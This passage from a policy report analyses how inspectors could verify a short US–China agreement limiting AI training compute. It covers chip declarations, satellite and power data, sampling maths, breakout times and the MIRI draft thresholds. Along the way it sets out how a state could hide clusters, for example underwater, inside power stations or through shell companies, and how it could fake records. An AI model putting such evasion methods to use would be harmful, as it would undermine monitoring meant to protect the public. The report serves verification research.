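Under the MIRI draft, a government accused of a violation would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation did not settle the matter, the council could order a challenge inspection, and the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. A site with 100,000 H100s could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in less than five days. For a three-month deal, the parties would do better to let inspectors already at a site ask for an explanation on the spot.

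A more serious problem is that the council decides by consensus. As long as the United States and China are its only members, either could block a challenge inspection on its own territory, and apparently also a finding that it had broken the agreement. The draft requires operators to switch off chips when the Technical Body cannot verify their use, but each council member may veto the body's decisions. These vetoes make the agreement easier to sign, but they also mean that the joint institutions could act against either of the two main parties only with its permission.

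The parties could change the default, so that an inspection goes ahead unless both vote to stop it. They could also agree that disputed chips stay switched off while the joint commission meets. A false accusation would then shut down legitimate business, so each side should have only a few shutdown requests during the three months.

Inspectors could send the same factual report to both capitals at once, as the Americans did in Sinai, and let each government judge it. This is more realistic than relying on a vote, because no voting rule can force either country to accept a verdict. The commission would try to settle any dispute, and the agreement would list limited responses, such as extra visits or a matching suspension of access, that a government could use without ending the deal. In their reports, inspectors would have to separate what they saw from what they suspect. For example, "Hall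 B was drawing power and we were refused entry" is a finding that both governments can examine, while "the company was training a forbidden model" is an inference that the inspectors probably could not prove.

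## What could inspectors check in the first weeks with existing tools?

In the first weeks, inspectors could count the chips at the largest declared data centres and confirm that a hall is switched off. They would find it much harder to check what running chips are doing, and they could not rule out a hidden site of 10,000 chips or more.

Inspectors need the host's permission for visits and cameras, but little or no permission to use records and images. A new inspection body would start with records and images and use them to decide which sites to visit.

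| Tool, in order of use | What it shows | Access it needs | What covers its main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Where owners say their chips are | A duty to answer | Sales records |
| Sales and shipping records | How many chips went to which buyer | Suppliers' books and customs files | Visits to buyers |
| Satellite and thermal images | Large buildings, cooling equipment and heat | None | Electricity data and visits |
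| Electricity data | The most computing a site could be doing | Utility records or a meter on site | Visits, to look for other power supplies |
| Site visits and chip counts | Which chips are there that day | Entry, with escorts | Seals and cameras |
| Seals and cameras | Whether anyone has moved or restarted equipment | Permission to install them and return | Resident inspectors |
| Resident inspectors | What happens from day to day | Passes, desks and perhaps read-only logs | Private interviews |
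| Interviews and whistleblowing | Plans, false records and hidden projects | Private contact with staff, and legal protection for them | Physical checks of what people report |

### Declarations and sales records

Inspectors need a declaration to plan their visits, but it lists only what the owner chose to report. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), an advisory brief, cautions that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight. Iraq and Syria both left weapons off their declarations. Even a false declaration is useful because it commits the owner to a specific account. If inspectors later find an unlisted site, they have evidence of a breach without having to show what its chips were computing.

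Sales records are a good test of a declaration because they come from the chips' seller rather than their owner. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes requiring the leading chip producers to hand over their production and sales records, which inspectors would compare with the declared total. Suppose the records show 5 million chips going to companies in one country, and those companies declare 4.9 million. The other 100,000 might be in a secret cluster, but they might also be broken, in a warehouse or resold abroad. A 2% error in the records would also produce a gap this size, which is as many chips as one very big data centre holds. As with Iraq's weapons, such a gap would justify further investigation but wouldn't prove cheating.

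*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests searching customs data for chip imports that far exceed what a region's declared sites need. Governments already do similar work. The US State Department's Blue Lantern programme checks buyers of American defence equipment before licensing, before shipment and after delivery. Banks could also flag unusually large purchases of AI hardware.

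A party could cheat by buying through shell companies, using older chips or making its own. Domestic production matters most for China, because MIRI points out that China's own industry makes some notable AI chips. American suppliers' sales records would not include those chips, and would list a smuggled chip under its first buyer. China would have to open its own producers' records, and inspectors would need to visit a sample of buyers on both sides.

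Despite these gaps, Scher and Thiergart expect chip tracking to be more reliable than searching for secret data centres. The buildings are hard to find, and several can be used together to train one model.

### Images and electricity data

Satellite images let a government study another country's data centres without its permission. Epoch AI's *Data Centers*, a public database of the largest sites, combines high-resolution images with permits and knowledge of how companies build such facilities. Analysts can estimate a site's power from its cooling equipment, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. But 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch's warning that real cooling capacity can be twice or half the estimate, depending on fan speed, so a site estimated at 100 megawatts might be anywhere from 50 to 200.

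Satellite images are still a useful check on other sources. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that public listings of data centres vary in completeness and accuracy, and images give analysts independent evidence.

Thermal images could help show whether a known site is running. The public satellite Landsat-8 has a resolution of about 100 metres, which is too coarse to pick out individual cooling units, but one newer commercial satellite has a resolution of 3.5 metres by day and night. Wasil and colleagues think infrared images are particularly promising for finding concealed sites because heat is difficult to mask, though they say a developer could still evade detection by building underground or pumping the heat into a large body of water. Factories also give off heat, so inspectors would need electricity data or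 a visit to find out what a warm building contains.

Inspectors could use electricity data, from the utility or a meter they install, to estimate the most computing a site could do. Economists have similarly questioned China's official growth figures because they looked too high for the country's energy use. A host could mislead inspectors by placing a data centre inside a power station, where its consumption would never pass through the public grid.

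Inspectors also have to know which chips a site has before they can interpret its electricity meter. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that one site in Nebraska has the computing power of 199,000 H100s and 237 megawatts to run its computing equipment, or about 1.2 kilowatts per H100. Epoch projects that by the third quarter of 2028 the site will have the equivalent of 904,000 H100s and 395 megawatts. The same meter reading would then correspond to almost three times as much computing.

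### Visits, seals and cameras

On a visit, inspectors can determine what type of chips a hall contains, roughly how many there are, and how they connect to power and to each other. But inspectors see the site only on that day, so a host could fill empty racks with chips from elsewhere and remove them afterward. Inspectors can make this harder by visiting several sites at once and sealing the racks before they leave.

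Between visits, inspectors can use numbered seals to tell whether anyone has opened a server cabinet, and cameras at the exits to tell whether anyone has carried equipment out. Neither shows what the chips are computing. Cameras also have blind spots and can lose power, and a skilled host might copy a seal, so inspectors have to return at short notice to compare the seals with their own photographs and review the recordings.

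### Resident inspectors

An inspector who is at the site every day can investigate a broken seal or a dead camera immediately. The United States already requires two resident government inspectors at each of its nuclear power plants. MIRI proposes placing a few American and Chinese auditors inside AI companies as well, to check that a company that has promised to stop frontier research is working only on products.

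AI Frontiers goes further and proposes "Whole-Lab Inspection", which would give American and Chinese inspectors broad physical access to frontier companies. Inspectors could read, but not change, internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. They would start with the jobs that use the most compute and ask staff to explain them. According to AI Frontiers, companies already keep most of these records, and many even record employees' screens and keystrokes, so inspectors could start without new technology.

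This is probably the strongest check available for research and for permitted work, but AI Frontiers overstates its reliability by calling it "robust". The records come from the host's own systems, and a government planning to cheat could edit them or keep a second set. Even at OpenAI, which had invited METR in, the first transcripts were far from complete. Inspectors could test for missing records as METR did, but they might need weeks to understand a large company's systems.

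Each country would also open its leading companies to its main rival. AI Frontiers argues that their secrets leak anyway, because employees change jobs and spies can bribe staff or break into networks. That may be true of research ideas, but it is a weaker argument for letting a rival read all of a company's code, and neither government is likely to accept such access in the first weeks. Resident inspectors at data centres, with access to a limited register of computing jobs, seem more realistic.

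### Interviews and whistleblowing

People can tell inspectors about things that no meter or seal would reveal, such as a second set of records. Baker and colleagues think the results of whistleblower programmes would depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. The results of interviews depend on how well those people can lie.

A hidden cluster is much more likely to be reported if many people know about it. If 200 people know and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one will is about 87%. If only 20 know, the chance is about 18%. Both figures may be too high, because people's decisions to report are not independent and one credible threat could silence everybody.

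Employers can also stop staff from contacting inspectors, so Wasil and colleagues suggest regular face-to-face interviews. If inspectors interview many employees in private, an informant does not have to stand out by asking for a meeting. Wasil and colleagues also cite the rewards offered by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. Three people shared $83 million for revealing that the investment bank Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money. Their information led to a $415 million settlement in 2016.

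That programme operates inside one legal system. An engineer in China who told American inspectors about a secret cluster could face espionage charges, as could an American who spoke to Chinese inspectors. Both governments would have to promise immunity for reports on a short list of subjects, and staff might not trust that promise. Some reports would also be mistaken or malicious, so inspectors should treat a tip as a reason to visit a site, not as proof of a violation.

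### Checking a site with 100,000 chips

Suppose an owner declares 100,000 H100s at one site. Inspectors cannot examine them all, so they choose some at random. If a share *p* of the chips is missing or fake and inspectors check *n* of them, then:

chance of finding at least one fault = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of the chips are missing, 300 random checks have a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, chance of finding at least one missing chip. The number of chips at the site hardly matters, so 300 checks would work almost as well for a million chips. The share missing matters much more. For the same 95% chance, inspectors would need only 29 checks if 10% of the chips were missing, but about 3,000 if 0.1% were.

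The 95% figure rests on several assumptions:

- Inspectors have a complete list of chip positions and choose from it at random.
- The host learns which positions they chose too late to fill a gap or swap a chip.
- Inspectors recognise every missing or fake chip that they check. If they spotted only half of them, the chance would fall to 78%.
- The checks are independent of each other.

Operators commonly install H100s eight to a server, so inspectors could easily choose checks that aren't independent. If they opened 38 servers and looked at every chip inside, they would check 304 chips. But if the host had removed whole servers, these would count as only 38 independent checks, with about a 32% chance of finding a gap. Inspectors should therefore open 300 different servers. If a pair of inspectors took ten minutes per server, two pairs could finish in about 25 hours, or three to four working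 days.

Even if inspectors found no faults, some chips could still be missing, because the sample would have at least a one-in-twenty chance of overlooking a shortfall of up to 1,000 chips. The sample also would not reveal extra chips that the owner never listed, so inspectors should also pick racks on the floor at random and check that each one appears on the list.

Inspectors could next check the site's electricity use. If each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, network and cooling, the whole site draws about 140 megawatts at full use. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) gives a similar figure of about 150 megawatts for 100,000 H100s. The chips alone account for about 70 megawatts.

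If the meter reads 10 megawatts, at most about 7,000 chips can be running at full power. That is strong evidence that most of the site is idle, provided the meter covers every source of electricity. Large data centres usually have backup generators, so inspectors should measure the power entering each hall, not just the power from the grid.

However, a mostly idle site can still break the rules. At the rate used earlier in the report, 7,000 chips could perform about 2×10²⁵ FLOP in three months. To confirm a complete halt, inspectors would have to go hall by hall to find out what is using the last 10 megawatts.

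A reading of 140 megawatts shows that the chips are busy, but not whether they are training a model or answering users' questions. According to MIRI's *Summary*, a short guide to verifying AI agreements, inspectors could learn which patterns of power use and network traffic are harmless if the host let them observe sample jobs. But a host could cheat by imitating those patterns.

### Switching off, approved work or a limit

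The same site could operate under three different orders, which differ greatly in how much inspectors would have to establish.

| Order | What inspectors must establish | What they can use at once | Likely confidence at a declared site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off | No chip is running | Hall meters, sealed breakers and repeat visits | High |
| Run only approved work | Every significant job is one the parties approved | Job registers, resident inspectors and restricted network links | Moderate if the records are honest, low if the host fakes them |
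| Run freely below a limit | No model has used more than the limit, counting all sites | The same tools, plus a total for every model | Low, except where a site is too small to reach the limit |

#### Switching off

The host disconnects the power to each data hall, and inspectors seal the breakers, read the meters and make unannounced visits. Even one running rack is a breach, so inspectors do not need to see any code. MIRI calls this "technically straightforward" but costly.

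#### Running only approved work

Here inspectors have to look at the jobs themselves. In the first weeks they could read the operator's register and ask staff what each job does, starting with the largest. They could also have technicians restrict the network links between small groups of chips, as Scher and Thiergart propose, to make large training runs harder.

A job listed in the register as "customer service" might be something else. Inference can also be part of forbidden research, for example when a company runs thousands of copies of its own model to design the next one. AI Frontiers would have inspectors track how much compute a company uses for internal inference and limit how long its AI agents may work by themselves. MIRI would require developers to report any training run above 10²² FLOP and submit its code, which inspectors would compare with a list of permitted methods. Both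 ideas could work with an honest host, but they would expose more of its secrets than reading a meter would.

#### Running freely below a limit

Under a limit, even a complete and truthful list of jobs isn't enough, because inspectors must add up the compute each model has used across every site. Electricity use can rule out a run above the limit only at small sites. By the figures above, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP uses about 10 gigawatt-hours, so a site that averaged less than about 4.5 megawatts over three months could not have completed one on its own. The site with 100,000 chips uses that much electricity in about three days, so inspectors cannot tell from its meter whether every model stayed below the limit.

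The parties could also mix the orders within one site, for instance by switching off most of the halls and allowing approved work in the rest, so resident inspectors would have fewer jobs to follow.

### Undeclared sites

These checks don't help if the owner never lists the site. To find unlisted sites, inspectors depend mostly on sales records, intelligence, images and informants. Koopmanschap and Barten have published the most detailed estimates of how detection becomes harder as sites get smaller.

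| Size in H100s | What an outsider might notice | If nobody hides it | If a state hides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | A very large power supply and cooling plant | Detectable | Hard to hide, but inspectors cannot rule it out |
| 10,000 | Cooling towers too big for the building | Mostly detectable | Inspectors cannot rule it out |
| 1,000 | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Much harder to detect | Harder still |
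| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | Not detectable from outside | Not detectable from outside |

A site with 10,000 H100s fits into about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do, so an array of towers beside a 2,000-square-metre building is unusual. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like that of many ordinary buildings.

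The evidence for a boundary near 10,000 chips is thin. It comes from one classifier that the researcher Joshua Clymer built to recognise data centres. In its sample, the classifier identified every facility above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that level, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that this result does not establish how small a site intelligence agencies could find.

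Epoch AI, as quoted by 404 Media, is less optimistic and warns that it can miss data centres below 100 megawatts. Clymer's figure is probably for recognising a data centre in an image, and Epoch's for working out where to look. Inspectors' task would be more like the second, although they could also use secret intelligence and demand records.

Inspectors could use utility records to decide where to look. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts. Some other businesses also draw a lot of power day and night, such as cryptocurrency mines, of which the US government has identified 137 in the United States. Inspectors could work through a list of this length, but they could not pick out sites with 100 chips from millions of ordinary commercial customers. This method also needs the cooperation of the country under suspicion,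 which could leave a site off the list or give it its own generators.

Other estimates start from the number of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think that on the order of a million chips would remain unaccounted for after analysts had traced what they could, which gives a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. In a post on covert projects, MIRI guesses that a full verification effort would miss between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents, but acknowledges that "nobody knows". If all of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips counted as H100s, this range would be between 0.05% and 2.5% of them.

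A state that wanted to hide a big cluster would have to choose a suitable place. Teague and colleagues studied the seabed, where companies have already run small data centres in sealed capsules. A site with 100,000 H100s would need perhaps 75 to 100 capsules, and satellites would probably not detect its heat. The rise in water temperature is roughly:

temperature rise = heat released ÷ (heat capacity of seawater × current speed × width of the site × depth of mixing)

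A site 100 metres wide that released 200 megawatts of heat would warm the water by about 0.3°C, assuming the heat mixed to a depth of 10 metres and the current was 0.17 metres a second. Most coastal currents are faster, so the warming would usually be smaller, and natural variation would hide even a 0.3°C change. Underwater microphones might pick up the hum of the transformers from 5 to 20 kilometres away, but ships and wind farms hum at the same frequencies.

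Building and repairing an underwater site would be much harder to conceal. Only about 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the power cables such a site would need. Large training runs also break down often. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, the run was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Many repairs require someone to clean or reconnect a cable by hand. Teague and colleagues therefore consider a mine or an ordinary-looking industrial building a more likely hiding place, because trucks can deliver the chips and technicians can walk in.

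Inspectors can probably ignore phones and home computers at first, because a government could hardly use enough of them in secret to train a frontier model. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* cites an estimate from Plan A, a proposal for an international AI deal, that training one model on these devices would take 5% to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world.

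None of these figures comes from a trial in which one team hid a large data centre and another searched for it. *Additional Research for Plan A* describes its modelling of covert projects as a best guess and reports that team members had different intuitions. Wasil and colleagues recommend exercises in which people try to evade the checks. A government could run such an exercise domestically before any deal by disguising a real data centre of about 10,000 chips and giving its own analysts three weeks to find it.

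## How strict should limits on AI be while checks are weak?

If inspectors could miss a hidden site with 10,000 chips, an agreement has to forbid more than the activities that are dangerous in themselves. It needs a safety margin, meaning a distance between what it permits and what the parties fear. The margin has to be wide enough that inspectors can catch a cheat who is still crossing it:

breakout time > detection time + response time

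Breakout time is how long a party would need to reach the dangerous capability once it starts to cheat. American officials used the same measure for Iran's uranium. Detection time runs from the start of the cheating until the other side has evidence it will act on. Response time runs from then until the action takes effect. If inspections are slow or unreliable, the parties can satisfy the rule only by setting stricter limits, which lengthen the breakout time.

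*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of a pause between two rival countries on a similar condition. In the model, a country that discovers cheating responds by resuming its own development, so it only has to restart before its rival catches up. Restarting protects its lead but doesn't remove the danger if both countries fear losing control of AI. They would then need a response that stops the cheating, such as sanctions or sabotage, which would probably take longer.

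### A worked example

Suppose that training a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ FLOP. Nobody knows the real figure, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, so this one only illustrates the rule. If each chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, as in the earlier examples, then:

breakout time in seconds = FLOP needed ÷ (number of chips × 4 × 10¹⁴)

Ten thousand hidden chips would need about 289 days (2.5 × 10⁷ seconds). A government that seized one million declared chips from inspectors would need about 3 days. If better algorithms cut the requirement to a third, the hidden chips would need about 96 days.

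| Chips available | Days for 10²⁶ FLOP | If the requirement falls 3 times | If it falls 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,894 | 965 | 289 |
| 10,000 | 289 | 96 | 29 |
| 100,000 | 29 | 10 | 3 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 | 1 | 0.3 |

The main difficulty with hidden chips is detecting them. Suppose a response takes 30 days and inspectors have a 10% chance each month of finding the site with 10,000 chips. They would have about a 59% chance of finding it in time. If algorithms improved threefold, that chance would fall to about 21%. To have a 90% chance of finding the site in time, inspectors would need a 24% chance each month before the improvement and 65% after it.

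The hidden site could also be larger. Inspectors might miss as many as 500,000 chips, the upper end of the range given earlier, and with that many the run would take less than six days. Hiding so many chips in one place would be very hard, and spreading them over many sites would slow the training. Even so, negotiators shouldn't treat 289 days as the worst case.

Seizing declared chips is easy to detect, because a government that expels the inspectors has revealed the breach. But the other side would then have three days to respond, and few sanctions work that fast. The complaint procedure that Scher and colleagues propose could use up five days before anyone even ordered an inspection. The parties therefore need to leave declared chips in a state from which nobody can quickly start a large run:

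breakout time = time to restore the chips + time to train the model

A seal on a circuit breaker adds almost nothing to the restoration time. If the operator also removed the high-speed links between groups of chips, and replacing them took 60 days, breakout time would rise from 3 days to 63. The links would have to be kept where the host could not easily retrieve them, and inspectors would have to make sure the host had no spares.

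An agreement might also deter cheating even if inspectors would probably miss a breach. In Gan's main example, a 32% chance of timely detection is enough to make cheating unattractive, because a government caught cheating ends up in a race that leaves it worse off. But a government that cheats anyway succeeds 68% of the time. This level of deterrence may be acceptable when the stake is a commercial or military lead, but it is a poor safeguard against a catastrophe.

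### Why a fixed limit weakens

Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the breakout time of the hidden site with 10,000 chips would fall from 289 days to 220 over a three-month agreement. After a year it would be 96 days, and after two years 32. A short agreement could therefore work despite this trend, but if the parties kept renewing it, either they would have to tighten the limits or the inspectors would have to get faster.

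The 2024 estimate may be too low if AI systems now do more of the research. If the compute needed fell tenfold a year, breakout time would drop from 289 days to 163 after three months and 29 after a year. Progress can also come in jumps. According to the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Another jump of that size would cut breakout time from 289 days to 40, perhaps with little warning.

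New chips shorten breakout time too. In Gan's model, compute doubles every six months even while both countries keep the pause. A follower that starts six months behind would need 12 months to catch a paused leader if it broke the pause at the start, 8.6 months if it did so after a year, and 5.7 after two. Inspectors who took ten months to discover cheating would be fast enough at first but too slow a year later, even if both sides had kept the rules until then. Gan chose the inputs for illustration. A follower with the same lag but as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months at the start.

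### Ways to widen the margin

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) grades many possible controls by technical readiness. "High" means no technological hurdle remains, and "medium" means the control still needs significant work.

| Measure | What it mainly guards against | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower training caps | Better algorithms making permitted runs dangerous | High for setting a cap | A small hidden site can break a low cap |
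| Power down or separate clusters | Seizure of declared chips | High | Lost services |
| Stop installing new chips | A growing stock of chips | High for shutting chip factories | Leaves existing chips in place |
| Restrict research | Falling compute requirements | Medium | Small projects are hard to find |

The high grade for controls at data centres covers switching off chips, limiting the links between them, and identifying workloads from outside measurements. The grade looks too generous for the last method, because a determined host might easily disguise its work.

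A lower cap gives the parties more time before better algorithms make a permitted run dangerous. If training runs become dangerous at 10²⁶ FLOP with today's algorithms, and algorithms improve threefold a year, a cap of 10²⁵ would last about two years and a cap of 10²⁴ about four. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, the caps would last about one year and two years.

The cap does less to delay a secret run. If compute simply added up, a cheat who started from a permitted model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP would still have to do 90% of the training needed to reach the assumed danger level, so lowering the cap further would gain little time. A lower cap is also easier to break. A thousand hidden chips could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days, and inspectors would probably miss them. But that run would still be far below the assumed danger level, and the margin between the cap and that level is there so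 that a missed run of this size is survivable.

Separating clusters costs less than switching them off, but its value depends on how long reconnection takes. The parties could measure this before signing by having technicians reconnect a real cluster.

Stopping new installations matters more the longer an agreement lasts. Barnett and colleagues cite a forecast that the world's AI compute will grow tenfold in two years. If the declared stock in the example grew that much, the time needed after a seizure would fall from about 3 days to 7 hours. At the same rate, the stock would grow by only about a third in three months, though a freeze would still mean inspectors didn't have to track new deliveries. Barnett and colleagues also propose halting chip production, and they think rival states could easily verify the halt independently.

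Scher and colleagues would let chip production continue under monitoring, possibly with annual limits. They estimate that destroying existing chips and the supply chain might lengthen breakout time to a decade or more, but they don't think this gain clearly justifies losing the chips' benefits.

Restricting research makes the compute requirement fall more slowly. If restrictions cut algorithmic progress from threefold to 1.5-fold a year, then after one year the hidden site would need 193 days instead of 96. Scher and colleagues would restrict research that makes general-purpose training more efficient, allows training outside monitored sites or improves AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

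Better security would also help, because a follower can copy the leader's ideas. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which knowledge spreads to the follower adds 2.9 months to the time it needs to catch up, while halving the growth of its research capacity adds only 1.3 months.

For a three-month deal, the most useful limits would probably be switching off or separating the largest clusters, combined with a freeze on new installations. Research restrictions would have little time to affect progress, and inspectors could not check them well.

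### The thresholds in MIRI's draft agreement

The draft by Scher and colleagues combines a low training cap, controls on clusters and research restrictions in a halt that could last decades. It does not freeze new installations, but new chips would have to go into monitored facilities. It sets these numerical limits:

| Limit | Rule | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP for training | No run may exceed it | It is below the expected danger level, with room for better algorithms |
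| 10²³ FLOP for post-training | No further training of an existing model may exceed it | Many large models are already public, but governments can still prevent major changes to them |
| 10²² FLOP for training | Larger runs need approval and monitoring | Models of this size have seemed harmless |
| 16 H100s in one cluster | Larger clusters must be in declared, monitored facilities | Few individuals own more, and 16 chips are too slow for a forbidden run |

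The chip threshold limits how quickly a cluster below it could reach the training thresholds. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s could reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. They assume faster, less precise arithmetic than the examples above. At 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per chip, the same runs would take about 18 days and five years. The 16 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so a hobbyist is unlikely to cross the chip threshold by accident.

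They would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limit training compute instead. They deliberately set the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP below what developers were already using. DeepSeek-V3, which they described as near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent because its limits forced the naval powers to scrap existing ships.

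Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the numbers are guesses. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a parallel version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets a limit of 16 chips and notes that this is twice the level the book calls clearly safe.

The thresholds also become less strict as algorithms improve. If algorithms have improved threefold a year since August 2025, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in December 2026 produces about as capable a model as 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP would have in August 2025. That is more compute than DeepSeek-V3 used. To keep the original margin, negotiators would have to lower the cap to about 2.3 × 10²³ FLOP.

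### What compute limits miss

A model can improve a great deal after its main training through post-training, in which developers adjust it further, for example by rewarding it for solving problems. Scher and Thiergart focus on large training runs but expect substantial danger to come from post-training and from running existing models. The MIRI draft allows up to 10²³ FLOP for post-training, which 1,000 chips could perform in three days. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Governments cannot recall those whose weights are public, so a small hidden site could start from one of them.

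A developer can make a model more capable without further training by writing better instructions, giving it tools, or letting it use more computation on each problem. None of this counts towards a cap on training compute, and neither does using a permitted model for AI research. If a model is already dangerous to run, the agreement must also control inference, which requires more intrusive checks. Scher and colleagues cite this as a reason to stop early.

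Inspectors can hardly detect research on small systems, and such research might also produce an approach unlike today's. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would not be robust if such an approach succeeded with much less compute. Such a discovery would reduce the FLOP needed in the breakout formula by an amount nobody could estimate beforehand.

### What strict limits cost

Switching off a cluster stops everything it does, including work for hospitals and businesses that depend on it. The hardware also loses value while it stands idle. At the price Scher and colleagues give for 16 H100s, a million would cost about $31 billion. If the chips last four years, leaving a million of them idle for three months wastes about $2 billion, not counting lost revenue or harm to users.

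Strict limits would also hinder safety research, because researchers need chips to test models and study how they work, and some safety methods involve training. Scher and colleagues would allow exemptions for safety evaluations, even above the main cap. A developer could abuse an exemption, because a method for making a model follow instructions can also make it more capable. An interim agreement could reserve a small, separately monitored cluster for approved safety work.

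Gan's model suggests that continuing safety research during a pause is worth some difficulty. In the model, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race and 27% if both pause for 12 months while safety research continues. These figures depend on assumed risks and an assumed rate of learning, so they do not predict what a real pause would achieve. Gan also finds that governments could sustain an agreement for longer if it committed both to the same safety research, because cooperation would then be worth more to them.

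Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the MIRI draft has wider drawbacks. The United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and governments could misuse the power to track researchers. They answer that unrestrained development carries a greater risk of authoritarian control, because a few people might end up controlling a superintelligence. That argument is strong when the alternative is a decades-long race, but a three-month agreement would still need rules to protect researchers from surveillance unrelated to AI.

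### Are broad limits politically impossible?

Scher and colleagues accept that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt. But they argue that leaders who understood the danger would act, since even a 10% chance of human extinction would be intolerable. Governments could also work through the draft's stages as their concern grew. Waiting would make the task harder, because more chips would spread and controls might have to cover models already in use.

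The weak point is the assumption that leaders will come to share this view of the risk. In one version of Gan's model, unrestrained development carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Once six months of safety research had made the threat to resume racing credible, governments could sustain an agreement for about four months. With a 25% chance of catastrophe and the same monitoring cost, they could sustain it for only about three days. The exact periods mean little, but a government that thinks the danger is smaller will give up less to avoid it.

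The objection is therefore strong against an immediate, decades-long halt. It is weaker against a short agreement signed in a crisis, because leaders would already be frightened and the economic loss would have an end date. Negotiators could also make strict limits easier to accept by applying them only to the largest clusters, although smaller sites would remain a risk. Looser limits would cost less, but negotiators should not loosen them so far that a party could break out before anyone could respond.

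### How limits could relax as checks improve

Better checks can either make an existing limit safer or allow a looser one. Suppose inspectors need 180 days to find the hidden site with 10,000 chips and a response takes another 30. The total of 210 days is less than the original breakout time of 289 days, but far too long once better algorithms have cut breakout time to 96. If new methods reduced detection time to 45 days, the total would fall to 75 days, again less than the breakout time, but the parties would have little room to loosen the limits.

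Koopmanschap and Barten point out that reliable checks on chip activity would let permitted work continue, lower monitoring costs and make an agreement easier to accept. Services should return first, with the parties switching on more chips for inference once inspectors can show that a running cluster is not training a model. The parties could allow approved training when inspectors can confirm each job, and return to a general cap only when inspectors can add up the compute each model has used across all sites. At each step, the parties would need to recalculate the breakout time, because chips that are already running are quicker to misuse.

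Knowing exactly what every chip is doing would not make a more capable model safe, so raising the cap requires separate evidence of safety. Scher and colleagues suggest waiting to raise it until researchers have spent years successfully solving problems in controlling AI, experts agree that the methods work, and governments have strong protections against misuse.

Limits have to be faster to tighten than to relax. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could change the thresholds immediately if delay posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Either the United States or China could block that approval. In *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a majority of a 15-member council would decide. Two rival governments could not copy that arrangement, but they could reverse the MIRI draft's default, as with disputed inspections,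 so that an emergency limit stays in force until both vote to lift it.

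## How would better methods be developed and brought into use?

To let chips keep running under an agreement, inspectors need to check what the chips are doing without seeing the host's secrets. Researchers are working on four main methods: chip attestation, recording network traffic and re-running samples of the work, proofs about training, and physical measurements. By late 2026 parts of each had worked in products or small trials, but nobody had shown that any of them could withstand a state determined to cheat.

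### Chip attestation

A chip with attestation carries a secret key. When it starts up, it computes a hash of its software, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one bit. The chip signs the hash with its key. An outsider then checks the signature and compares the hash with that of approved software.

According to *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, companies already sell processors, AI chips and network chips that can prove they are genuine and have the latest security updates. Confidential computing, which runs code in a sealed part of a chip, also lets an outsider verify which code is running there.

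*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, explains why this is not enough between rivals. Current versions typically cannot handle large-scale training or the biggest models, whose weights fill several terabytes, and they give limited protection against physical attacks on the chip. An American inspector in China would rely on a key inside a chip that Chinese engineers could take apart, and China would have to trust the American company that designed the chip. Baker and colleagues add that insecure chips might need replacing.

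Making a chip that both countries trust may be unrealistic. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* recommends that the field give this goal very low priority. Researchers have shown that a factory can sabotage a chip by changing the trace impurities in its silicon, without adding any circuits, and even an electron microscope would be unlikely to reveal the change. Arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

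### The hasher and the auditor

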